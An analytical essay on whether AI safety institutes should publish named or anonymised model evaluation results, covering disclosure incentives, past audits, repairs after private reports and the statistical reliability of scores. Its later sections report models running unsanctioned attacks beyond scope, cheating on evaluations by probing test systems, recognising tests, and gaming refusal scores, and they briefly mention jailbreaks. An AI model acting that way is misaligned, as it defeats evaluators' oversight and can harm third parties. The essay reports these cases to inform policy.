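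An anonymised label gives a developer some protection even if experts can work out which model it refers to. If the institute names Alder, a newspaper can report that the institute found Alder unsafe. A newspaper that has only an expert's guess has to be more careful, and Alder's developer can decline to comment.

### What readers learn from a labelled score

Scores published under anonymised labels still show the range of results and the worst case. They also show whether a weakness is common, which is sometimes the most important finding. In its 2024 tests, which labelled models by colour, Britain's AISI found that basic jailbreaks worked on every model whose safeguards it tested. Any company using a similar model had good reason to worry, and naming the models would have added little.

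Names matter more when the results differ. Suppose the five invented models refuse 98, 97, 96, 95 and 40 out of 100 harmful requests. A minister can learn from the anonymised scores that good safeguards are possible and that one developer doesn't have them. A hospital that uses one of the five models learns that it has a one-in-five chance of using the one with weak safeguards. Most hospitals can't test the model themselves, and those that can would be repeating the institute's work.

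The label also leaves the four developers whose models did well under suspicion. They could end this by announcing which labels are theirs, if their agreements with the institute allow it. But once all four have done so, readers can work out which model refused only 40 requests. Permanent labels mostly benefit developers with poor results.

An outsider can try to check a result published under an anonymised label by running the public part of the test on every likely model. If one model's scores match closely, this confirms the result but also identifies the model. If none match, the outsider can't tell whether the institute made a mistake or tested a different version.

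#### When the labels change

Readers also can't see whether a developer has fixed a fault unless each model keeps its label from one report to the next. Suppose Model C refuses 40 requests in spring, and in autumn each of five newly labelled models refuses at least 85. Readers can't tell from these scores whether the developer of Model C repaired the model's safeguards, or did nothing and the institute left the model out of the second round.

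It is worse to reuse the same letters for different models, as the Korean and Singaporean institutes did, because readers may wrongly credit a developer with fixing a model.

An institute could give each model a permanent code, such as "Model 17", and list the version and test date in each report. Readers could then see whether a model's problems were fixed without knowing its name. However, each new report would add clues to the model's identity, and anyone who identified it once could connect it to its whole record. A permanent code is therefore better for developers that expect their results to improve than for those that don't.

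### When the lowest scorers refuse

Anonymised labels look better if the alternative is no result at all. Suppose an institute tests ten models, which score 50, 55, 60 and so on up to 95, with a mean of 72.5. If the developers of the four lowest-scoring models refuse publication, the public sees six accurate scores from 70 to 95, but their mean is 82.5, ten points higher than the mean for all ten models. A reader who considers any score under 70 dangerous would conclude that none of the models is dangerous, although four of the ten are by that standard.

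| What the institute publishes | Visible mean | Lowest visible score | Models named |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten by name | 72.5 | 50 | 10 |
| Six by name, after four refusals | 82.5 | 70 | 6 |
| Six by name and four under labels | 72.5 | 50 | 6 |
| All ten under labels | 72.5 | 50 | 0 |

With labels, the mean and the worst case are correct again, so a minister who wants to know how safe the models are as a group can use the third row as well as the first. The third row still has the same gap for a buyer as the second, because the four models most worth avoiding are unnamed.

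An institute that has to accept refusals could at least publish how many there were. Saying that a report covers "six of the ten models we tested" would warn readers that results are missing, even if the institute can say nothing else about the other four models.

### Whether silence gives a bad score away

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that buyers should treat a seller's silence about quality as bad news. If sellers can prove their claims at no cost, and buyers know that every seller has the information, sellers with good news will publish it and only those with bad news will stay silent.

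Suppose everyone knows that the institute tested all ten models, but no score is public yet. Buyers assume that each model has the average score of 72.5, so the developers of the five models that scored 75 or more gain by publishing. The unpublished scores now range from 50 to 70, with an average of 60, so the developers of the models that scored 65 and 70 publish too. The remaining three scores average 55, so the developer of the model that scored 60 publishes. The developer of the model that scored 55 then publishes for the same reason, which leaves one model that everyone knows scored 50.

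This works only if buyers know which models were tested. Where it works, a right of refusal does little harm, because refusing is nearly as damaging as a bad score. Suppose instead that the ten are a random selection from 40 models on the market, and the institute doesn't publish a list. The four lowest scorers refuse, so buyers see 34 models without scores. Those four average 57.5, and buyers have no reason to expect the 30 untested models to average less than 72.5. The average for all 34 is then about 70.7, so refusing barely harms the developer of the lowest-scoring model. Even the developer of the model that scored 70 would do slightly better by refusing.

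For a long time, Google didn't say whether any government institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so outsiders could conclude little from the absence of a result.

Even with a list, buyers need to know who refused. An institute may hold back a result because it contains dangerous details, because the test failed for technical reasons, or because its government has told it to stop publishing. Unless the institute rules these explanations out, a developer that refused can let buyers assume one of them applies. Many buyers will never think about a missing score, so it won't hurt the developer's reputation with them.

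An institute that allows refusals can discourage them by marking each model on its list "published", "refused by the developer" or "withheld by the institute". Such a list would also reduce the protection developers get from anonymised labels given on request, as under South Korea's policy. If the list names ten models, and the institute publishes six scores of 70 or more under the models' names and four scores between 50 and 65 under labels, a buyer can tell which four models to avoid, but not which of them scored 50. A developer could prevent this only by requesting labels for all its models and giving up the publicity from good scores.

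## Whether naming changes what developers and users do

No study appears to have measured how developers or users respond when an AI safety institute names a model. The closest evidence comes from an older technology, facial analysis software.

### Three named companies and two others

In 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. They used photographs of members of parliament, roughly balanced by gender and skin tone. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. The audit, called Gender Shades, named the companies behind them: Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, which makes Face++.

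The Gender Shades auditors borrowed their disclosure procedure from software security. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed, and the names became public on 9 February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

The table gives error rates in per cent. The "gap" is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

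| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Error, May 2017 | Error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9 | 1.6 | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6 | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7 | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

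This is roughly what one would expect if naming works, but the study can't prove that it does. It covered only five companies, and the named ones weren't chosen at random. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have started out worse and improved as much as the others. The press and civil rights groups were also paying more attention to biased software at the time, so some of the updates might have come out anyway.

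The study also can't separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the private warning. IBM took 66 days to release its new version. If the count starts with the December notice, as the dates suggest, the new version came out two weeks after the names became public. IBM had probably begun work before the names came out, knowing that publication was coming. A better test would include companies that received a private report and never faced any publicity.

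Raji and Buolamwini believed it mattered to name several rivals at once, because an anonymised audit draws attention to no particular company and an audit of a single company puts no pressure on its competitors. This is plausible, though they had no anonymised group for comparison.

### What the companies left alone

Later work found that the improvements were narrow. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. By then, auditors had publicly tested Microsoft's and Amazon's systems on guessing gender, and both companies had released new versions. Clarifai had not been publicly audited.

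On gender, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. Amazon's result is particularly interesting because it had done so badly the year before, when it was one of the companies outside the original audit. (The photographs were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

The earlier audits had not covered guessing age, and on that task the gap was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon. Raji and colleagues suggested that companies may fix only the tasks that someone audits in public. But they had no earlier results for age to compare with. Guessing age may also be a harder task, and Clarifai's gap on it was 11 points without any audit.

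Attempts to fix a fault can also do harm. IBM built a new collection of faces from Flickr photos to make its software fairer. The owners had licensed the photos for public use, but neither they nor the people pictured had agreed to their use in a face recognition dataset.

Institutes that name models in only some of their tests could lead developers to focus on those tests and neglect the others. The British institute's named reports in 2026 were mostly about cyber-attacks, so a developer worried about headlines had more reason to work on how its model handled hacking than on how it answered biology questions.

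### Death rates in heart surgery

Economists and doctors have studied public grades in medicine for much longer. New York began publishing death rates after coronary bypass operations around 1990. It named hospitals but withheld surgeons' names until the newspaper *Newsday* sued and won in 1991. Pennsylvania soon started a similar scheme.

Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, had fallen by 41% between 1989 and 1992. But Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld pointed out the following year that hospitals had begun recording many more risk factors, such as chronic lung disease. If patients look sicker on paper, the state expects more of them to die, so the same number of deaths produces a lower adjusted rate.

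Surgeons could also improve their results by turning away the patients most likely to die. In 2003 the economists David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere, before and after publication began. They found that the grades led to more operations on healthier patients, higher spending and worse outcomes, especially for the sickest. They concluded that the grades did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

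Few patients used the grades. Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein surveyed heart surgery patients in Pennsylvania and reported in 1998 that only 12% had known about the state's guide before their operation. Fewer than 1% both knew the correct rating of their surgeon or hospital and said it had mattered much to their choice.

A developer could game a safety score in much the same way. If an institute publishes how many harmful requests a model refuses, the developer can raise the score by making the model refuse anything that sounds even slightly dangerous, including a nurse's question about overdoses. An institute can catch this by also asking the model similar but harmless questions.

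### Repairs after private reports

The best evidence for the consent view is that developers have quickly fixed faults that institutes reported privately. In July 2025 CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

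The British institute worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025 the institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. When the institute found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute tried again. The two met roughly every week. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and in response OpenAI changed the products, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters.

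OpenAI reported that the institute thought the safeguards had become much stronger. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated methods to get past all of them, and set off many warnings while developing an attack. A real attacker would probably have lost the account before succeeding.

Anthropic had a similar experience with both institutes, which tested the filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several repairs. After one universal jailbreak, the company redesigned its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than blocking only that attack. It was still using a more recent jailbreak to improve its defences.

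OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent in one business day, and publicity could hardly have made it act much faster. The testers also depended on private access. Anthropic gave them unprotected models, details of its safeguards and its filters' live scores, and was in daily contact with them at critical times. The British AI Security Institute acknowledged in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its tests had benefited from such access.

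Still, the companies wrote these accounts themselves, and they had little reason to mention a weakness they had decided was too expensive to fix. The British institute's own statement, published with the companies' posts, referred readers to those posts for the details. An independent account might also include the weaknesses the companies did not fix.

Some of these repairs came after release. CAISI found the ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities in the released product, and Anthropic's testers found some weaknesses after deployment. By contrast, in December 2025 Computer Weekly quoted Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, as saying that the government worked with developers to find vulnerabilities and "fix them before they are widely used".

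These cases also don't show that findings must stay private after a repair. In September 2025 OpenAI itself published the product's name, the general nature of the vulnerabilities and the attack's success rate. If that did no harm, CAISI could presumably have published the same facts then.

The kind of weakness the testers found also matters. OpenAI had strong reasons to fix a fault that let attackers impersonate its customers. A developer has less reason to hurry if the repair is expensive or makes the product less useful, and the harm would fall on people who aren't its customers. Publicity could make more difference for that kind of weakness, but none of the private cases tests this.

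### Repairs after public findings

Repairs that followed a public report naming the model are harder to find. The British institute's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra illustrates the difficulty. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

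Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After the institute rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

Help Net Security mentioned no change by OpenAI in response to the report, but its article appeared only a day later, too soon to expect one. The institute had tested the model before its release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. OpenAI's normal safeguards are meant to block such attacks, so the company could argue that the public version needed no repair. If OpenAI did change something, it might have done so before the report came out.

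The institute's August report on unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is no easier to interpret. The clearest change came from the institute itself, which promised to tighten its tests. Anthropic also described changes that summer, but they related to three incidents it had reported itself on 30 July, a few days before the institute's report.

CAISI's September 2025 report naming DeepSeek could have provided a better test, because DeepSeek had no known private arrangement with CAISI that could otherwise explain any fixes. But CAISI's next report on the company measured only the new model's capabilities, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek had made its models harder to hijack or jailbreak.

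No repair can be traced to a particular report that left the models unnamed, though such repairs may well exist. The British institute's *Trends Report* of December 2025 showed that one system took much longer to jailbreak than another released six months earlier, but readers can't check whether the same company made both, or whether it had acted on the institute's findings.

The private cases are better documented, but this doesn't mean that private reports work better than public ones. An institute that gives developers its findings early will see many repairs before publication, whatever it plans to publish. Developers may make some of these repairs because they expect a named report, as IBM perhaps did in 2018. To measure the effect of naming, an institute could give every developer the same private findings and the same time to respond, but tell only half of them that it would publish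 their names.

### Whether users of DeepSeek took notice

In its September 2025 report, CAISI noted that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. This figure shows how popular the models were before the report warned about them. No study seems to have isolated the report's effect on their later use, or the effect of CAISI's later reports about other Chinese models.

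Comparing downloads of DeepSeek's models before and after 30 September would not show whether CAISI's report changed how much people used them. Downloads might fall because a rival released a better model, or rise because DeepSeek released one. A researcher could compare DeepSeek with other Chinese models that CAISI had not yet named, but people might have treated the report as a warning about all Chinese models. Download counts are also a poor measure of use, since a company can download a model once and run it for thousands of customers.

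Users would probably respond more to findings about risks to themselves than to findings about risks to other people. A business whose AI agent is easily hijacked could lose its own passwords and data, so it has good reason to switch models. If a model answers too many malicious requests, much of the harm falls on strangers. A customer who wants a cheap coding assistant may not care about that, and a criminal might prefer such a model.

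A report that names a model can even attract customers to it. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was often cheaper to run than an American rival. A buyer who had never considered a Chinese model could have read that finding as a recommendation, whatever CAISI intended.

### Kakao's publicity for its own scores

The Korean institute's December 2025 evaluation gave Kakao a favourable official result. On 18 August 2026 Kakao announced good safety scores for two newer models, Kanana-2-1.3B-Instruct and Kanana-2-3B-Instruct, but these came from its own tests. According to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*, Kakao used its own evaluation platform and a benchmark called AssurAI.

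It had built AssurAI with the Korean university KAIST and the Telecommunications Technology Association, as part of a science ministry project. The association had also helped the institute with the official evaluation, so a hurried reader could easily mistake the August scores for another official result.

AssurAI has 9,560 test items in 35 risk categories, which Kakao regrouped into five. An AI model graded the answers. The smaller Kanana model led Google's by only 0.02 overall. But 정 reported for the Korean news agency Newspim that the smaller model was well ahead on crime and illegal acts, and that the larger Kanana model was well ahead on sexual content and child protection and on violations of rights.

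Kakao advertised its own scores after the official result, but it might have done so anyway, since it had helped build the benchmark and any company likes to announce that it has beaten Google. Still, the announcement shows that at least one developer considered safety scores worth publicising, and Kakao said it would extend pre-release safety testing to its future public models. If more developers want such publicity, named results could encourage them to improve, at least on the tests they expect to advertise.

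A company's own score can also be accurate but misleading. After Gender Shades, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Readers could see the difference because the outside test covered the same product and named it. The Korean institute's published result can't be used to check Kakao's August scores in this way, because it concerns an older model.

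## Whether the results are sound enough to carry a name

A wrong score does more harm when the model is named, because the error is then attached to a real company. The institutes know how rough their tests can be. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. It described three tiers: automated tests that take a few days, tests with some manual work that take one to two weeks, and intensive expert testing that can take several weeks. It expected low accuracy from the first tier and acknowledged that tight timelines were a particular problem before a release.

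### Three successes in ten

In April 2026 Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version then completed it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the model had become twice as good.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit a result reasonably well. A model with a true success rate of about 7% would succeed three or more times in ten attempts only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of about 65% would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time. The exact interval for three successes in ten attempts therefore runs from about 7% to 65%. The last two rows of the table are hypothetical and show the same proportions with four times as many attempts.

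| Successes | Observed rate | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 40 | 30% | 17% to 47% |
| 24 of 40 | 60% | 43% to 75% |

One version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the other in 6 of 10. If the versions were equally good, chance alone would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37), so the difference is not statistically significant. With the same success rates over 40 attempts each (12 and 24 successes), p would be about 0.01.

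Even so, three successes show that the model can complete the attack, since nobody gets through 32 connected steps by luck. This may be the most important fact for a security team, because an attacker can keep trying. At a true success rate of 7%, the bottom of the interval, an attacker who made 20 attempts would still have about a three-in-four chance of succeeding at least once.

Failures are weaker evidence than successes, because a model that fails ten times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 31%. If an institute writes that a named model "could not" complete a task, it should therefore give the number of attempts.

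More attempts would help, but they are expensive. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) for each attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit. AISI also reported the average number of steps completed, which makes better use of ten attempts because it counts partial progress.

Small gaps between percentages can mislead in the same way. Digital Watch described GPT-5.5 as "ahead" of Mythos Preview on expert-level cyber tasks, by 71.4% to 68.6%. But in AISI's April report, Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert-level tasks. Its two scores differ by 4.4 points, perhaps because the tasks or the version changed, while the gap between the two models is only 2.8 points. The whole set had 95 tasks across four levels of difficulty. Even if all 95 had been at expert level, a score near 70% could be off by about 9 percentage points either way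 as an estimate of how well a model does on such tasks.

### The software around the model

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same benchmark, using two different harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model has to figure out without instructions. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness used OpenAI-designed features that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

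The two headline scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons. But the harness mattered at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns are valid. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it gives each model the same plain set-up. The other column is closer to what a customer could get with OpenAI's own features. Comparing a number from one column with a number from the other is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many articles, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. The fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still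 a very large improvement.

GPT-5.6 Sol's developer, OpenAI, had already complained about the model's low score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history got too long. After OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but others can try to repeat the result because the model and the games are public.

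Testers also have to decide how much computing an agent can use before they stop it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out that a single score doesn't show this choice. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that in AISI's tests on seven benchmarks, larger computing budgets raised success rates by up to 25%, and newer models benefited most. A limit can therefore understate the newest model's lead even when it is the same for every model.

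AISI sets a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can finish. It explains that without the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate the estimate. The limit makes models comparable over time but understates what each can do.

A model can also score badly for reasons other than lacking the skill being tested. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found problems such as refusals and faulty use of tools. A model that refuses a hacking task may still be able to do it.

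An institute can catch some of these faults by first reproducing a known result. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used the developer's recommended settings and matched the developer's own score on a set of science questions. That makes it hard for DeepSeek to blame CAISI's less flattering results on a faulty installation. DeepSeek could still object to the agent software, which the science questions don't test.

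### One name for several versions

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it claimed a leap in hacking ability, and sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 was about as good. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces part of this disagreement to the name. An "early" version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5. The "April" version, which Anthropic gave to selected partners, was much stronger, but people used the same name for results from both.

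Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index. On that index, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so even this much larger body of evidence leaves some doubt about the size of the gap. Some of the benchmarks could also no longer separate the two models, because both scored close to the maximum.

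The sceptics had real results for a model called Mythos Preview. They could have avoided the confusion only if every report had identified the version tested. An institute that tests a model before release often has a version that no customer ever uses.

Safeguards cause a similar problem. In the tests that led to its July incident, the UK AI Security Institute switched off the developers' cyber filters, and it acknowledged that the test conditions were "not reflective" of how the public gets the models. The tests were a reasonable way to learn what a capable attacker might do with the underlying model, but a poor guide to what an ordinary customer would see.

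These choices distort results in opposite directions. Removing safeguards can make a model look more dangerous than the product on sale, while a tight limit on computing can make it look less capable than it is. A reader who doesn't know the settings can't even tell whether the score is too high or too low.

A customer also buys a whole product, with its own filters, tools and instructions. According to the UK AI Security Institute, members of the institutes' international network agree that evaluators should test whole systems too, but haven't settled how.

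### English scores and Korean users

Kim Myung-joo, the director of the Korean institute, argues that foreign scores can't settle whether a model is safe to use in South Korea, because the same model may get different safety results in Korean and English. 김's interview with him gives no figures for the difference.

Tests in other languages suggest he is right to worry. In the American tests of Kimi K2 Thinking, the model's answers agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points far more often in Chinese than in English. A reader given the model's name and the result for only one language would get the wrong impression of how it answers in the other.

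An accurate English result for a named model could give Korean buyers false confidence about how the model performs in Korean. An institute can mostly avoid this by stating the test language beside the score. Testing the model in every language people use it in would cost more and require reviewers who can judge the answers.

### Choosing the rival

The same scores can make a model look excellent or mediocre, depending on which model it is compared with. CAISI published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. In rounded figures, DeepSeek's model equalled or beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on all eight benchmarks that have scores for both. Against GPT-5.5, it tied on one benchmark and lost on the other eight.

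CAISI published both sets of scores and explained why it chose GPT-5.4 mini for comparing costs. But someone could still promote DeepSeek by citing only its comparison with GPT-5.4 mini, or warn people off it by citing only its comparison with GPT-5.5, without changing any scores. The Korean institute's report on Kanana has the same weakness, since one of the two foreign models that Kanana beat was about 17 months old.

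An institute can guard against bias by choosing the comparison models before it sees the results, and by including both the leading model and the closest alternatives in price or size. This is especially important when the institute's government wants domestic models to do well.

### Models that notice the test or cheat

Some errors don't show up in a list of settings. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment with the open-source AI agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain it. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

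The experiment shows that an agent can work out who is testing it, but not that the agent changed its behaviour as a result. Still, a model that recognises a safety test might behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, and would then look safer than it is. A model could also look more dangerous than it is if it took an attack for a harmless exercise and did something it wouldn't do to a real target.

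Cheating can inflate a score as well. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested for this sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tasks, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the testing software for answers. AISI had set up one test wrongly, which made it impossible to solve. The model taking it kept looking for a way around the problem and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems.

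The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). If Mythos Preview had about as many runs, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, although several runs on the same task are not fully independent. Unlike the range results, these rates come from enough runs to support a cautious comparison between named models.

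AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has affected those results. It can't guarantee this, because models described their attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time when asked, and often didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning. AISI also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left both models out of that part of the analysis. A named comparison can therefore be uneven because one developer let testers see more than another did.

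### Publishing the faults with the score

Supporters of naming have a good reply to most of these objections. An institute can publish the model's version, the settings, language, number of attempts and comparison models, and let the developer respond. Replacing the model's name with a label does not improve a bad test. If a faulty harness gives "Model B" 8% when it should have 38%, the score is just as wrong, but fewer people can notice the error.

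The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol is the best example. Because the low score was published under the model's name, anyone who doubted it could run the same model with different settings. OpenAI did so and explained publicly what it had changed. When ARC Prize later tested Astra, it published results from both harnesses and promised to keep doing so, with each condition labelled. ARC Prize might have made this change anyway, but readers now have both numbers and know why they differ.

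Institutes usually show their results to the developer in private, which can also correct mistakes. But the developer would mostly complain about scores that are too low, and has little reason to report a mistake in its favour. Rivals and independent researchers would look for those mistakes, but they need to know which model to test.

The reply works less well when the institute doesn't know about the error. An institute can state that it used 100 million tokens, but if it doesn't know that the model recognised the test and behaved better because of it, it can only describe the checks it made. If it found signs that the model had noticed the test, it should say so prominently or withhold the score, since no confidence interval covers that kind of error.

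When an institute tests a private version of a model with secret questions, outsiders can't repeat the test, even if the settings are carefully described. The developer can repeat at least part of it, so it is better placed than anyone else to respond to the results. Another government institute with its own access could provide a second opinion.

Readers may ignore the details too, as the articles about Astra did. Airbus Protect (2026) called the British evaluation the first to test Mythos rigorously "against real-world cyber capabilities", although AISI had warned that its ranges were easier targets than real networks. Labels wouldn't have prevented that mistake, which was about the test and not the model. But with a name attached, the mistake affects Anthropic's reputation, and a correction on page 20 may do the company little good. The warning needs to be in the same sentence or chart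 as the score.

Noisy tests are sometimes better suited to measuring a trend than to judging one product. AISI's February estimate of the doubling time for cyber progress was 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. An error in one model's score therefore has little effect on the trend, but it could be quite unfair to that model's developer. Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every model, such as a token limit that is too low.

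The objection that evaluations are still immature therefore justifies withholding some results, or waiting until the institute has replicated them. It rarely justifies publishing a result without the model's name. If an institute thinks a score is too unreliable to share with customers, it should at least ask whether the score is reliable enough to give to ministers.

### What a fair named report should contain

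The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to state their purpose before they test and define exactly what they are measuring. They should grade every model's output by the same criteria. They may need different prompts to get each model's best performance, and they should document every change they make. The network's guidance builds on NIST's draft best practices for automated benchmarks. The network also notes that the European Union's code of practice requires evaluations to be reproducible.

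These standards are useful but narrow. The network's guidance covers automated tests, mostly of capability. It does not cover safeguard tests, measures of how likely a model is to misbehave, or the interpretation of results. Developers whose models are named are likely to dispute those subjects most strongly.

Drawing on the guidance and on the errors in the British, American and ARC Prize tests, a fair named report should contain at least:

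- **The version.** The exact model version and the test date, with any difference from the product on sale, including whether safeguards were on.
- **The purpose.** What the test was meant to measure and what it left out, such as active defenders on a simulated network.
- **The set-up.** The harness, tools, prompts, language and computing budget, with any changes made during testing. The institute can withhold dangerous details if it says what kind of detail is missing.
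- **The uncertainty.** The number of tasks and attempts, with an interval beside each main score.
- **The comparisons.** Why the institute chose the other models, when it chose them, and whether it put equal effort into getting good results from each.
- **The checks.** How the institute looked for refusals, broken tools, cheating, leaked test questions and signs that the model had recognised the test.
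- **The developer's response.** A short reply next to the finding, and a dated correction if either side later proves to be wrong.
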